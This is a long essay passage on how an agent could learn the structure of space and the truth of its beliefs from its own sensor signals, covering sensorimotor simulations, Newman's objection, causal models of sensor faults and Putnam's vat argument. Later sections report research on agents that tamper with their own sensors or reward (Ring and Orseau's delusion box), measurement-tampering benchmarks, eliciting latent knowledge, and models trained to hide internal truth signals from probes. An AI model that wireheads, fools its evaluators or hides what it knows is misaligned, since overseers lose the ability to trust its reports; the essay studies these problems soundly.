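- The signals depend smoothly on the current command and the current state of the environment, without any delay.
- The environment stays still while the agent measures the effects of its own commands.
- The environment also moves while the agent holds its command constant, and its movements include rigid ones.

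In the simulation, the experimenters kept the lamps still when required. An agent on its own could partly check whether its surroundings have stayed still by repeating a command. If the earlier signals return, the environment probably hasn't moved, but on a busy street they would rarely return.

### What the number six leaves open

Six rigid motions don't establish that space is Euclidean, the flat space of school geometry. Any three-dimensional space with the same curvature everywhere has six, whether it is flat, positively curved like a globe or negatively curved like a saddle. Likewise, in two dimensions, a flexible patch has three motions on both a globe and a flat plane, since it can slide in two directions and turn. Philipona and colleagues say that the six reflect the Euclidean motions. This is true of the rat's world, because they wrote its equations, but the number alone doesn't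 show it.

Finding six motions also doesn't quite establish that space has three dimensions. An agent with one camera in each of two separate flat worlds would find three motions per world, or six in total. To infer three dimensions from six motions, an agent has to assume that things can turn freely in every direction.

To settle these questions, the agent would have to measure whether the order of its movements matters. On a flat floor, moving a metre forward and then a metre to the left, without turning, leads to the same place as moving left first. On a globe, the order can matter. Suppose a coin sits on the equator and the whole surface can make two quarter-circle rotations, one that carries the coin east along the equator and one that carries it north to the pole. If the eastward rotation comes first, it puts the coin on the axis of the northward rotation, so the coin stays on the equator.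 If the northward rotation comes first, the coin reaches the pole and stays there during the eastward rotation.

In flat three-dimensional space, an agent can find three independent motions whose order never matters, the three shifts. In the two kinds of curved space it can find at most two, and in the pair of flat worlds it can find four. Measuring how much order matters would therefore distinguish all these cases. The Lie bracket is the difference that order makes for very small movements. Philipona and colleagues had not used it in the published simulation, but they reported their first successful experiments with it. It would also allow the program to separate shifts from rotations, which the program had found only in mixtures. A robot in a corridor would need very precise measurements to detect slight curvature, which makes hardly any difference over a few metres.

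Another way to measure curvature is to send out signals and time their return. *Spacetime events from the inside out* (2025) describes a simulated agent that emits light pulses and learns how their return time depends on the direction of its head. The agent could learn this relationship in a flat space and in two model curved spaces, using only internal sensors and actuators. But one of the curved models was equivalent to Maxwell's fish-eye, a lens in which the speed of light varies from place to place. An agent that relies only on light therefore can't tell whether it is in a curved space or in a flat one filled with such a lens. To decide, it needs a bridge hypothesis about how light travels.

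### From dimensions to a map

In *Discovering space* (2018), Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues used cancelled changes to build a map. They simulated a four-jointed arm that moved in a plane and had an eye with six light receptors at its tip. The eye looked at an object made of ten lamps. The arm had one more joint than it needed, so many combinations of joint angles put the eye in the same place. The agent could treat two combinations as equivalent if they gave the same signals whatever was in front of the eye.

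When the object shifted, the agent looked for joint angles that restored the earlier signals. Each shift gave it one more point on the map. At first the distances on the map were wrong, and a path that was straight on the map was curved in the plane. To correct the distances, the agent cancelled the same shift from different starting points and gave all these movements the same length. Straight paths on the map were then also straight in the plane.

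The map had no scale or fixed orientation, because the agent couldn't tell from its signals how long a metre is or which way is north. It also left out the eye's rotations, because the object never rotated and so the agent never had a rotation to cancel. *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018) describes a related simulation in which the agent's map included the eye's orientation as well as its position.

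Laflaquière and colleagues admit that they used the equations of the arm and the object's actual displacement, which a naive agent would not have. The simulation therefore shows that the signals contain enough regularity for a map, but not that an agent could find it by exploring.

They also point out that an agent can find too few dimensions or too many. If the object could also move towards or away from the plane, an arm confined to the plane could not cancel that movement, so the agent would treat it as a change in the object itself, like a change of colour. If an agent can adjust the sensitivity of its eye, it can cancel a change in the lamps' overall brightness, so brightness will look like an extra dimension of space.

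This could happen with the rat if all nine lamps could also dim together, affecting only its eyes. The environment would then have 28 ways to change the signals instead of 27. The total would still be 35, because the rat could produce the same effect by narrowing both pupils. The program would find 14 + 28 − 35 = 7. The agent could discover that one of the seven is unusual, but only by measuring more than their number. Dimming can come before or after any movement without affecting the result, and no rigid motion in three-dimensional space has this property.

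### Space as the agent's invention

Terekhov and O'Regan draw a more radical conclusion from such results. They simulated an agent with a small retina that slides around inside its body and internal sensors that register the retina's position. Whenever the scene shifted, the agent listed every pair of retina positions, one from before the shift and one from after, at which its signals matched.

For a given shift, this list was the same no matter what had moved. A list the agent made when a circle of lamps shifted also worked for a square, a triangle and a star. The agent therefore had something like a concept of a shift, independent of what shifted. It could also chain several lists together and recognise that two different routes led to the same place.

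Terekhov and O'Regan then describe an agent that can't move and lives in a world of continuous musical notes. It has a single hair cell that vibrates in response to sound, and it can adjust the cell's stiffness to tune it to a higher or lower pitch. When a chord changes to the same chord at a higher pitch, the agent can restore its earlier signals by retuning the cell. It can make the same kind of lists as the agent with the retina, and they work for single notes and for chords. For this agent, intervals between notes take the place of distances, and the musical scale takes the place of space.

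They call this a "false notion of space" and conclude that the space we perceive may also be only a construct. In their view, there may be no physical space at all.

The musical agent shows that an agent can't infer physical space just from being able to cancel some changes. But the agent did not invent the structure it finds. The chords in its world do go up and down in pitch, and a rise of two notes followed by a rise of three is a rise of five. The agent would be wrong only if it thought the chords were moving through a room. It can describe its signals in other ways, but it can't choose which changes it can cancel or how they combine.

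*Space as an Interventional Invariant* (2026) distinguishes mathematical, physical and perceptual space. It defines perceptual space by what an agent can do and observe. Two histories leave an agent in the same perceptual state if every way of acting afterwards would give the same probabilities of future observations. The musical agent has discovered facts about its perceptual space, but whether a physical space produces them is a separate question.

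### Correspondence as shared structure

Correspondence theories of truth offer one account of what would make a map like this true. Some correspondence theorists hold that a true statement has the same structure as the fact that makes it true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the truth that the cat is on the mat can resemble the fact in structure even though it doesn't resemble a cat. J. L. Austin objected in 1950 that this approach reads features of our language into the world. The objection has less force against the rat's six motions, because the program found that number by measuring its signals, not by analysing a sentence.

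The mathematician Max Newman gave an exact definition of shared structure and illustrated it with a diagram of who knows whom in a group of people. The diagram has exactly one dot for each person, and a line joins two dots if and only if those two people know each other. The diagram and the group therefore have the same structure, even though dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

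An agent's memory can acquire the structure of its surroundings just by learning to predict. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (2024) gives conditions under which this must happen. Suppose an agent lives in a row of four places and can step left or right. Its sensor reads "green" in the leftmost place and "white" in the other three. To predict when it will next see green, it has to keep track of how many steps it is from the left end. If it always predicts correctly, and its memory makes no unnecessary distinctions, the memory must have four states, and each step must change the state in the same way that it changes the agent's place. In another example, a robot arm with three joints could acquire a copy of all its possible positions just by learning to predict when it will receive a click from its joints.

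### Newman's objection

Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world we don't perceive. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that if we knew only their structure, we would know hardly anything about them.

To see why, suppose an agent claims that some relation connects the first of three rooms with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. Suppose also that there is a door between each pair of rooms. The relation "has a door to" connects all three pairs, so it doesn't fit the claim. But we can define a relation, R, that holds only between the first and second rooms and between the second and third. R fits the claim, so the claim is true.

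The claim requires only that there are three things, so it would be just as true if the rooms had no doors, or if the three things were teapots. Newman pointed out that the same holds for larger collections. If a collection has the right number of members for a given structure, some relation among them has that structure. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that, on Russell's view, we could therefore discover only the number of things in the world by observation, and the rest would follow from logic.

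Newman considered whether Russell could exclude artificial relations like R, which is just a list of pairs. But it is easy to find relations that are more than lists. Suppose the middle room is named "a" and the other two are named "α" and "β". The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" connects the middle room with each of the others, but not those two with each other. This trivial but real relation forms a chain.

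Newman argued that Russell couldn't reply that only important relations count, because we can't compare the importance of relations if all we know about each one is which things it connects. Importance would then have to be a basic feature of the world that nobody can explain, which Newman thought absurd.

A recent reply treats only what measurements constrain as structure. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) gives the example of the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from the early universe whose temperature varies slightly across the sky. The variations form a precise pattern that any acceptable theory has to reproduce. This claim is nontrivial because it is about temperatures that astronomers can measure. The reply therefore depends on naming the relation, which is incompatible with the idea that we know only structure.

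Newman himself suggested a solution of this kind. If we know directly what it means for two events to be causally next to each other, then saying that the world has a certain structure *with respect to that relation* is informative, because it could be false, just as "the three rooms form a chain under 'has a door to'" can be false. Newman saw two problems with this solution. We first learn about the relation from our own perceptions, and we would have to extend it to things we never perceive, such as atoms. And if we know one relation directly, it is unclear why we couldn't know other things about the world directly too.

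Russell may have had this solution from the start. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that he already believed we perceive some relations, and that this was enough to meet the objection. Historians disagree on how much he conceded to Newman. Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text of Russell's letter to Newman of 24 April 1928.

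Linking a theory to observation doesn't completely solve the problem. Suppose a theory specifies the relations among the things we observe but requires only that everything else stand in *some* suitable relations. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that such a theory is true as long as its predictions about our observations are correct and there are as many unobserved things as it requires.

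Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two ways to understand Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations with a given structure exist, so, as Newman said, we know only how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of particular relations but not which things they connect, and we therefore know a great deal.

### Whether the rat's six motions escape the objection

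If the rat's program had found only that some relation among outside things has the structure of rigid motions, Newman's objection would apply, because anyone could define such a relation in any world with enough things in it.

But the program found that six independent changes in its signals could come either from its own commands or from the environment. This claim is about particular relations, such as "this command cancels that change", which the agent can test by sending the command. It can't redefine them to get a different number. If the camera in the earlier example were stuck on its rail, it could still adjust its iris, but the result would be 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 instead of 1. The claim could have been false, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

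So far, the claim is only about signals. To conclude that the things outside can move in six independent ways, the agent must also assume that something outside produces the changes it didn't cause, and that if its command is the same but its signals are different, the state of the outside world must be different too. These assumptions are a bridge hypothesis, which the signals don't prove. But if it is true, the agent knows something nontrivial about the outside world, because it knows how the states of that world are related by a particular relation, namely which signals they produce in response to which commands. This is close to the causal relation that Newman thought Russell needed, and an agent that can act has a good deal of experience with it.

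The agent still doesn't know what is moving. It could be lamps, musical notes or just numbers in a computer, as it was for the rat. It also can't yet judge a statement like "there is a wall ahead", because it can't work out what objects there are from six motions. Philipona and colleagues called extracting objects from the signals their "ultimate goal", which they had not yet reached. Until it can extract objects, the agent would have to posit a wall as a latent object and test the predictions that follow.

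## Telling a fact apart from a sensor reading

An agent that posits a wall must also distinguish the wall from the images it expects the wall to produce. "There is a wall ahead" and "my camera shows a wall" usually have the same truth value, so a robot whose camera has never failed could use one symbol for both. But their truth values can differ when the camera freezes or someone tapes a picture over the lens. To represent such cases, the robot needs a variable for the wall, another for the image, and a third for whatever can make the two differ.

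### A model with a wall, a camera and a fault

In a causal model, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. A small model for the robot has three arrows:

- wall → camera image
- camera fault → camera image
- wall → bump signal

The robot observes only the image and the bump signal, and has to infer the wall and the fault. Suppose its model contains these numbers:

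- Half of all corridors have a wall ahead.
- There is a 10 percent chance that the camera is stuck on an old picture of a wall. A stuck camera always shows a wall, and a working one shows a wall only if there is one.
- When the robot drives into a wall, the bump switch fails to close 2 percent of the time. It never closes without a wall.

The camera now shows a wall. The robot drives to where the wall should be, and the switch stays open.

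| Possibility | Before any signal | After the image | After the missing bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, camera working | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Wall, camera stuck | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| No wall, camera stuck | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| No wall, camera working | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The image rules out the last possibility, and the robot rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. When the expected bump doesn't come, the robot multiplies the probabilities of both possibilities with a wall by 0.02 and rescales again. The probability of a wall rises from 0.5 to 0.91 and then falls to 0.17, while the probability that the camera is stuck rises from 0.10 to 0.18 and then to 0.85.

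If faults persist, the robot can start the next corridor by assuming a 0.85 probability that its camera is faulty. When the camera shows a wall there, the probability of a wall is only 0.54, hardly more than without a camera. So the robot has learned from its own signals that one of its sensors is unreliable.

### What the robot has to assume

The robot could learn this only because its model allowed for a camera fault. If the model had given camera faults a probability of 0, the image would have made the robot certain that there was a wall, and it would have concluded that the bump switch was faulty no matter how often the switch stayed open.

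The result also depended on the switch being fairly reliable in the model. If the switch failed 90 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, the same image and missing bump would give a probability of 0.90 for a wall and only 0.19 for a camera fault.

The robot can't learn these failure rates from the camera alone. Suppose the camera shows a wall in 55 percent of corridors. This could happen if half of the corridors have walls and the camera sticks 10 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or if only 10 percent have walls and the camera sticks half the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). The robot can't tell these cases apart by taking more images. With three sensors whose errors are independent, it could use the method for the three judges, as long as at least one sensor is better than chance.

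The arrows in an agent's causal model matter as much as the numbers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes. His causal model has no arrow from the players' positions to the linesmen's reports, so he ignores the reports even though they are always correct. Similarly, a robot whose model had no arrow from walls to any of its signals could never find out about walls.

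Finally, the robot assumed that nobody moved the wall after the camera recorded it and before the robot should have bumped into it. If walls in its building often moved, a missing bump would be only weak evidence that the camera was wrong.

### Bridge hypotheses

The arrows into the robot's signals, with their numbers, form a bridge hypothesis. Bensinger, in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, explains why an agent can't do without one. His example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives colours in groups of four:

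1. cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta
2. cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow
3. cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta
4. cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow

Cai supposes that it is the middle tile in a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the four colours come from its neighbours to the south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses fit everything so far:

- Hypothesis A: black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. Adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades at each step, but there are several special cases in which tiles turn black or white instead.
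- Hypothesis B: adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades, with no special cases. The colours are as in A, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

A has the simpler bridge and B has the simpler laws. A predicts that the next four colors will be cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta, while B predicts cyan, magenta, cyan, magenta.

Without a bridge, neither set of laws would predict any colour in Cai's stream. B's laws, for example, imply that the northern tile will be grey next, but the stream contains colours and no tiles, so Cai has nothing to compare this prediction with. Calling the tiles "cyan" and "yellow" wouldn't help, because a hypothetical cyan tile is still not a cyan patch in the stream.

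An agent also has to limit how complicated its bridges can be. Bensinger points out that without a limit, the agent could defend a theory in which the universe is a single apricot and each atom has its own bridge to some complex experience. If the agent insisted on the simplest possible bridge, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own experiences. A sensible approach is to count the length of the laws and the bridge together. The Apperception Engine did this by counting, as part of a theory's length, the rule that a sensor is on whenever it is in a black cell.

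Engineers could avoid the issue by giving the robot a fixed rule, such as "the camera shows brick if and only if there is a wall ahead". Bensinger objects that engineers themselves aren't certain of such rules, and that an agent's hardware can change. A robot with this rule and a stuck camera would first suspect that its switch was faulty. If other tests then showed that the switch worked, the robot might conclude that it can drive through walls.

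### Inputs as part of the world

Bensinger complains more broadly that the leading theories of induction, including Solomonoff's, don't let an agent treat its own computations as processes in the world. An agent using Solomonoff's method looks for programs that output its data stream, and the world such a program describes need not include the agent's camera, wires or memory.

Whether a robot's model of the world includes its own sensors makes little difference until something happens to the hardware. Suppose the robot watches another robot crack its lens on a pipe. If its model includes its own camera as a glass object, it can infer that the pipe would crack its lens too and spoil its images. If the model doesn't represent any physical source for the images, the robot has no obvious reason to connect the accident to them. It might discover the connection by cracking its own lens, but it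 can't learn by experience to avoid a fall that would destroy its memory.

People came to understand their own brains by treating them as objects in the world. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood. According to Bensinger, scientists learned otherwise by looking at other people's brains under microscopes and concluding that their own must work the same way.

### When the agent changes its own sensor

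A robot can also create the mismatch itself, for example by using its arm to hold a photograph of a brick wall in front of its camera. Its prediction "if I raise my arm, my camera will show a wall" is correct, but "there is a wall ahead" is false. If successful prediction were the standard of truth, the robot would not be mistaken in believing there is a wall ahead.

The causal model can handle this case with an additional arrow from the arm command to the image. While the photograph is up, the camera shows a wall whether or not there is one, so the image gives no evidence about the wall and the probability of a wall stays at 0.5. But the robot needs to know how the photograph affects the image. Without the new arrow in its model, it would raise the probability to 0.91 every time it lifted its arm.

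Additional sensors help only if the agent's actions don't corrupt them too. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents thousands of short programs in which a diamond starts out in a vault. Three measurements then check for it: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a printed list of the contents. In one program, the code first replaces the shine measurement and the printed list with fixed answers. A robber then takes the diamond, but a rock just as hard remains, so all three measurements come out positive even though the diamond is gone.

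Would an agent choose to deceive itself in this way? Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the question with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's sensors. (This is the same Mark Ring who imagined the robot with a finger.) The box runs any program that the agent writes for it, and can replace what the sensors would have received. Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

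| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal in its input | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged by its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its input | Yes, to make the input easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently |

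The reinforcement-learning agent assigns probability p to there being a box and expects an average reward of r without using one. The highest possible reward is 1.

1. If the agent tries to use the box, it can expect more than p.
2. If it doesn't, it can expect less than p × r + (1 − p). This generously assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box.
3. Using the box is therefore better once p is greater than 1/(2 − r).

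With r = 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. The agent can still let through other information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer sense the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from a signal it wrote itself, because a signal it already knows can't rule out any environments. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs, and the last one strictly concerns an agent that already knows its true environment. They expect similar behavior from an agent that is still learning. However, each possible environment in their set-up is a program with a fixed output, so a screen of random dots would keep ruling out environments forever. The agent might therefore prefer watching the screen to exploring the corridor and learning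 about its walls.

The problem with the prediction-seeking agent arises when an agent chooses its actions in order to predict correctly, so it doesn't affect every agent that learns by predicting. For example, a demon in Sutton's Horde predicts what would follow from a given policy, but the robot's actions don't depend on the demon's score.

One remedy is to define the agent's goal in terms of its model of the environment rather than its inputs. A robot looking for walls would then rate a plan by the probability of a wall instead of the expected image, so it would gain nothing by lifting the photograph. Hibbard proposes this in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* and acknowledges that it requires an accurate model. He compares an agent with a bad model to a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. A robot whose model left out the photograph's effect would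 still lift it and think it had found a wall.

### Asking a model what it represents as true

In a hand-made causal model, an engineer can look up the probability of a wall. A neural network that has learned to predict camera images may also represent the wall, but nobody has labelled which part of the network does so. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, poses the problem of getting such a network to report what it represents.

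Christiano and colleagues give the example of a building that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and a program searches for sequences of actions that the predictor forecasts will leave the diamond in its place on camera. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good. Yet Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not have predicted the video correctly.

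They consider adding a "reporter" to the network, which would use the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter only on cases that they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human concepts.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

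They give different answers only when the tampering would fool a person. If people also make mistakes in the training cases, training favours the human simulator because the simulator copies those mistakes. More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every camera. The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals.

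Friedl and colleagues have since proved limits on any solution that relies on feedback about behaviour. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will learn to simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training that treats all equally capable agents alike may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The theorem doesn't show how likely this is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internal workings.

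Such methods have had some success with language models. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapted an interrogation technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto told eight models to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, then tried to determine from their internal activity which option each one recognised as correct. This worked 70 to 87 percent of the time on questions the models could answer, compared with 28 to 40 percent on questions they couldn't. Training a model to forget a subject reduced the signal to the level for unknown questions. But training a model specifically to hide the signal could defeat the method.

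A model's output scores can sometimes separate valid from invalid conclusions almost as well as its internal activity can, even when its answers don't. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe of its internal activity rated the valid one higher 96 percent of the time. The model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89 percent of the time. The score for "yes" was always higher, and correcting for this with a single number raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

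A probe that works on one kind of statement may not work on others. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Probes from some early layers classified these sentences almost perfectly but got nearly every sentence with "not" wrong. Probes from the middle layers handled both. Signs of whether a sum was correct appeared only in later layers, and statements that took several steps to work out were harder to classify.

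Methods that need few or no labels often find whatever stands out most in a model, as the probes that learned "banana" did. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether several of these methods could separate true political statements from false ones. Most picked up political leaning instead, and no method was reliable across all their tests.

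In all these experiments, the researchers already knew the correct answers, but the diamond problem is about cases in which they don't. Even a perfect direct translator would reveal only what the predictor represents, which could be wrong, as the suspicious referee's honest decision was.

### Armstrong's tracking test

All of this assumes that some internal variable represents the wall and not just the image of one. Under the test Stuart Armstrong proposes in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, an agent's internal variable is a symbol for a quantity, within a set of environments, if and only if knowing the variable allows one to predict the quantity well in those environments. The test does not depend on how the variable came about.

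Conditional entropy is one way to measure this. It is the average uncertainty about the quantity that remains once the variable is known. In the example, the robot starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether there is a wall, as with a coin toss. The camera's image leaves 0 bits if the camera always works, 1 bit if it is always stuck, and an average of about 0.24 bits if it has a 10 percent chance of being stuck.

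Armstrong's main example is a thermostat, which the philosopher John Searle had denied has beliefs about temperature. The thermostat's internal signal follows the temperature almost perfectly in a laboratory, but in an ordinary house the sun may shine on its thermometer, or someone may replace the wire connecting the thermometer to the thermostat. The signal then still follows the current in the wire but not the temperature, so Armstrong concludes that the thermostat is better described as measuring current. A person who wanted the right temperature would move the thermometer into the shade. A clever adversary could fool the person too, but might not be able to fool a superintelligent robot.

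The choice of environments can change what a symbol represents. If every cat in a network's training pictures is black and every dog is white, the same output represents "cat" and "black" equally well. Only an example like a white cat can distinguish the two meanings.

In a follow-up, *syntax vs semantics alarm better example than thermostat*, Armstrong considers ways of detecting an intruder in a greenhouse. A burglar can avoid a door alarm by using a window, and can defeat a heat-detecting camera by spraying its lens. A human guard is harder to fool, but someone disguised as a table might get past the guard and still set off the camera. Armstrong accepts that no computable agent can track a quantity in every possible environment.

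This gives a reasonable account of what a symbol is about and explains why a robot's symbol can be better read as "my camera shows a wall" than as "there is a wall ahead". It doesn't settle whether a particular statement is true, because a symbol that tracks walls in nearly every corridor can still be wrong in this one.

The test also requires an observer who can measure the quantity another way. Armstrong can say the thermostat is wrong because in his example he knows the temperature. An agent with only one thermometer has nothing to compare it with. It can calculate how well its variable *should* track the quantity, as with the 0.24 bits, but the result depends on its bridge hypothesis being right.

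An agent with more than one sensor can do part of the observer's job. The robot can use its bump switch to check its camera, because a photograph can't close the switch. It can also look for environments in which its symbol would fail. If it suspects that its arm is holding a photograph in front of the lens, it can turn around, which would move a real wall out of view but not the photograph.

An agent can also check whether an instrument has changed. Engineers can vary a radiation detector's settings at random and record the results as a signature. If the detector later responds differently to the same settings, someone may have tampered with it. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) tests whether a signature from one detector can reveal tampering with another of the same type. The robot could record a similar signature by varying its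 camera's exposure and focus. But if the camera was already faulty at that point, a later match would only show that it still has the same fault.

None of these checks would expose a simulator that altered every signal consistently.

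## What the statements are about if the inputs come from a simulation

If "wall" means the same in both memories, as the plain reading assumes, the robot is right that there is a wall ahead and its twin in the simulator is wrong. But if the twin's word refers to something in the simulator, its sentence has a different truth condition and might be true.

Semantic externalism is the view that the meaning of a person's words depends partly on their surroundings. Hilary Putnam gave a famous example in 1975. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that its lakes and taps contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water and which people there call "water". If a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth both say "there is water in this glass", the woman is right if her glass contains H₂O and her double is right if hers contains XYZ, even if neither has studied chemistry.

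### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how a symbol in a machine can refer to anything. Borstner and Šetar (2022), in *Non-Stupidity Condition and Pragmatics in Artificial Intelligence*, recount his comparison with someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. This would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language and impossible for someone learning it as a first, because every entry leads only to more symbols. Harnad's remedy was a system that stores copies of what it senses, learns from many such copies to sort things into categories, and attaches a name to each category.

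In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad restated the problem for language models. A person can ground a word directly, by learning through trial and error to recognise the things it refers to and to handle them correctly. She can also ground a word indirectly, through a definition, but only if she has already grounded the words in the definition. Someone who has never seen a zebra can learn the word from "a horse with stripes" if she can recognise horses and stripes. In a blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad estimates that a person needs about 1,000 directly grounded words to learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions.

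A model trained only on text has no directly grounded words, so in Harnad's view definitions can't ground other words for it. People can still learn what a zebra is from its output, as they can from a printed dictionary.

Harnad thinks that a robot could mean what it says if it could recognise and handle things as well as people do over a lifetime. The robot in the corridor falls far short of that standard, but it has some contact with walls. Harnad requires a direct physical connection with the things a word refers to, and the twin has none with walls, although it steers and predicts bumps exactly as the robot does. However, a second robot running the twin's program would recognise brick walls without further learning. So the twin has the skill and lacks a camera, and it isn't obvious that this lack should decide whether its word means anything.

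Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, replace the yes-or-no question with an audit. They check, for example, whether an agent acquired its own links between symbols and meanings, whether its interpretations match the intended ones, and whether they survive small disturbances such as typos or changes in lighting. They conclude that human language passes all the tests. They also conclude that language models match intended meanings well on linguistic tasks, but that success at tasks in the world has not shaped the models' internal states.

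However, the evaluator has to supply the intended meanings, because the audit only measures how well a symbol fits a given meaning. The twin will fail if the evaluator decides that "wall" should mean brick walls, but pass if the evaluator decides that it should mean walls in the simulator.

The symbol's origin also matters. If engineers typed the word "wall" into the program, they may have passed on their own meaning with it. Borstner and Šetar describe a condition, from the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, that nobody may install meanings in the agent beforehand or supply them from outside. Suppose the robot and the twin meet this condition by each inventing a symbol, W17, for whatever shows brick texture and stops them from moving. Suppose also that the simulator stores a record of each wall's position, size and texture, and uses these records to draw the twin's images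 and decide when to send a bump signal.

### Putnam's brain in a vat

The human version of the twin is a brain that has always been kept in a vat of nutrients, where a computer feeds it the signals it would receive in an ordinary life. *Brains in a Vat*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the sceptic's argument that you don't know you aren't such a brain, because your experience would be the same if you were. The sceptic concludes that you don't know anything about the outside world that would be false if you were one. Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, traces this kind of doubt to Descartes, who imagined first that he was dreaming and then that a demon was deceiving him.

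Putnam replied in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*. He supposed that the vat and the computer came into existence by accident, so that no builder could have passed on the meanings of any words. The argument has the following steps:

1. A word refers to a kind of physical thing only if its use has a suitable causal connection with things of that kind. An ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill has not drawn Churchill, because it has never had anything to do with him.
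2. The envatted brain's use of "vat" has no such connection with real vats. A real vat keeps the brain alive, but the brain uses the word in response to images of vats, which come from the computer.
3. So the brain's word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats. At most, it refers to the images or to whatever in the computer produces them.
4. For the brain's sentence "I am a brain in a vat" to be true, the brain would therefore have to be in one of the vats in its illusion. It isn't, because in the illusion it has a body and walks around.
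5. So the sentence is false when an envatted brain thinks it. It is also false when anyone else thinks it, because they aren't in a vat.

To conclude "I am not a brain in a vat", a thinker also needs Tarski's schema: my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is true if and only if I am a brain in a vat. Since the sentence is false, I am not a brain in a vat.

By the same reasoning, the twin's symbol W17 refers to the simulator's wall records, or to something close to them, so "W17 ahead" is true for the twin whenever there is a record at the right position. But the statement "I am connected to a simulator" is false for the twin, because its word "simulator" refers to simulators inside its simulated building.

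### What the vat argument leaves open

Putnam's argument doesn't apply to someone whose brain went into the vat yesterday. That person learned the word "vat" from real vats, so "I am a brain in a vat" is true for them, and most of what they now believe about their surroundings is false. Likewise, if a technician moves the robot's program into the simulator overnight, its symbol W17 still refers to brick walls the next morning, so "W17 ahead" is false when only a record is there.

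After 50 years in the simulator, the symbol might refer to the records, but nothing in the stream would show the change. The relocated program could also have the same stream as a twin program that has always run in the simulator. Only one of them would be right about W17, and neither could tell which one it was.

Another objection is that to use Tarski's schema, a thinker has to know that her word "vat" refers to vats. If reference depends on causes outside her, it seems she would first have to find out whether she is in a vat, which is what the argument was meant to settle. Defenders reply that any speaker can say that "vat" refers to vats, just as a person can say "I am here" without knowing where she is.

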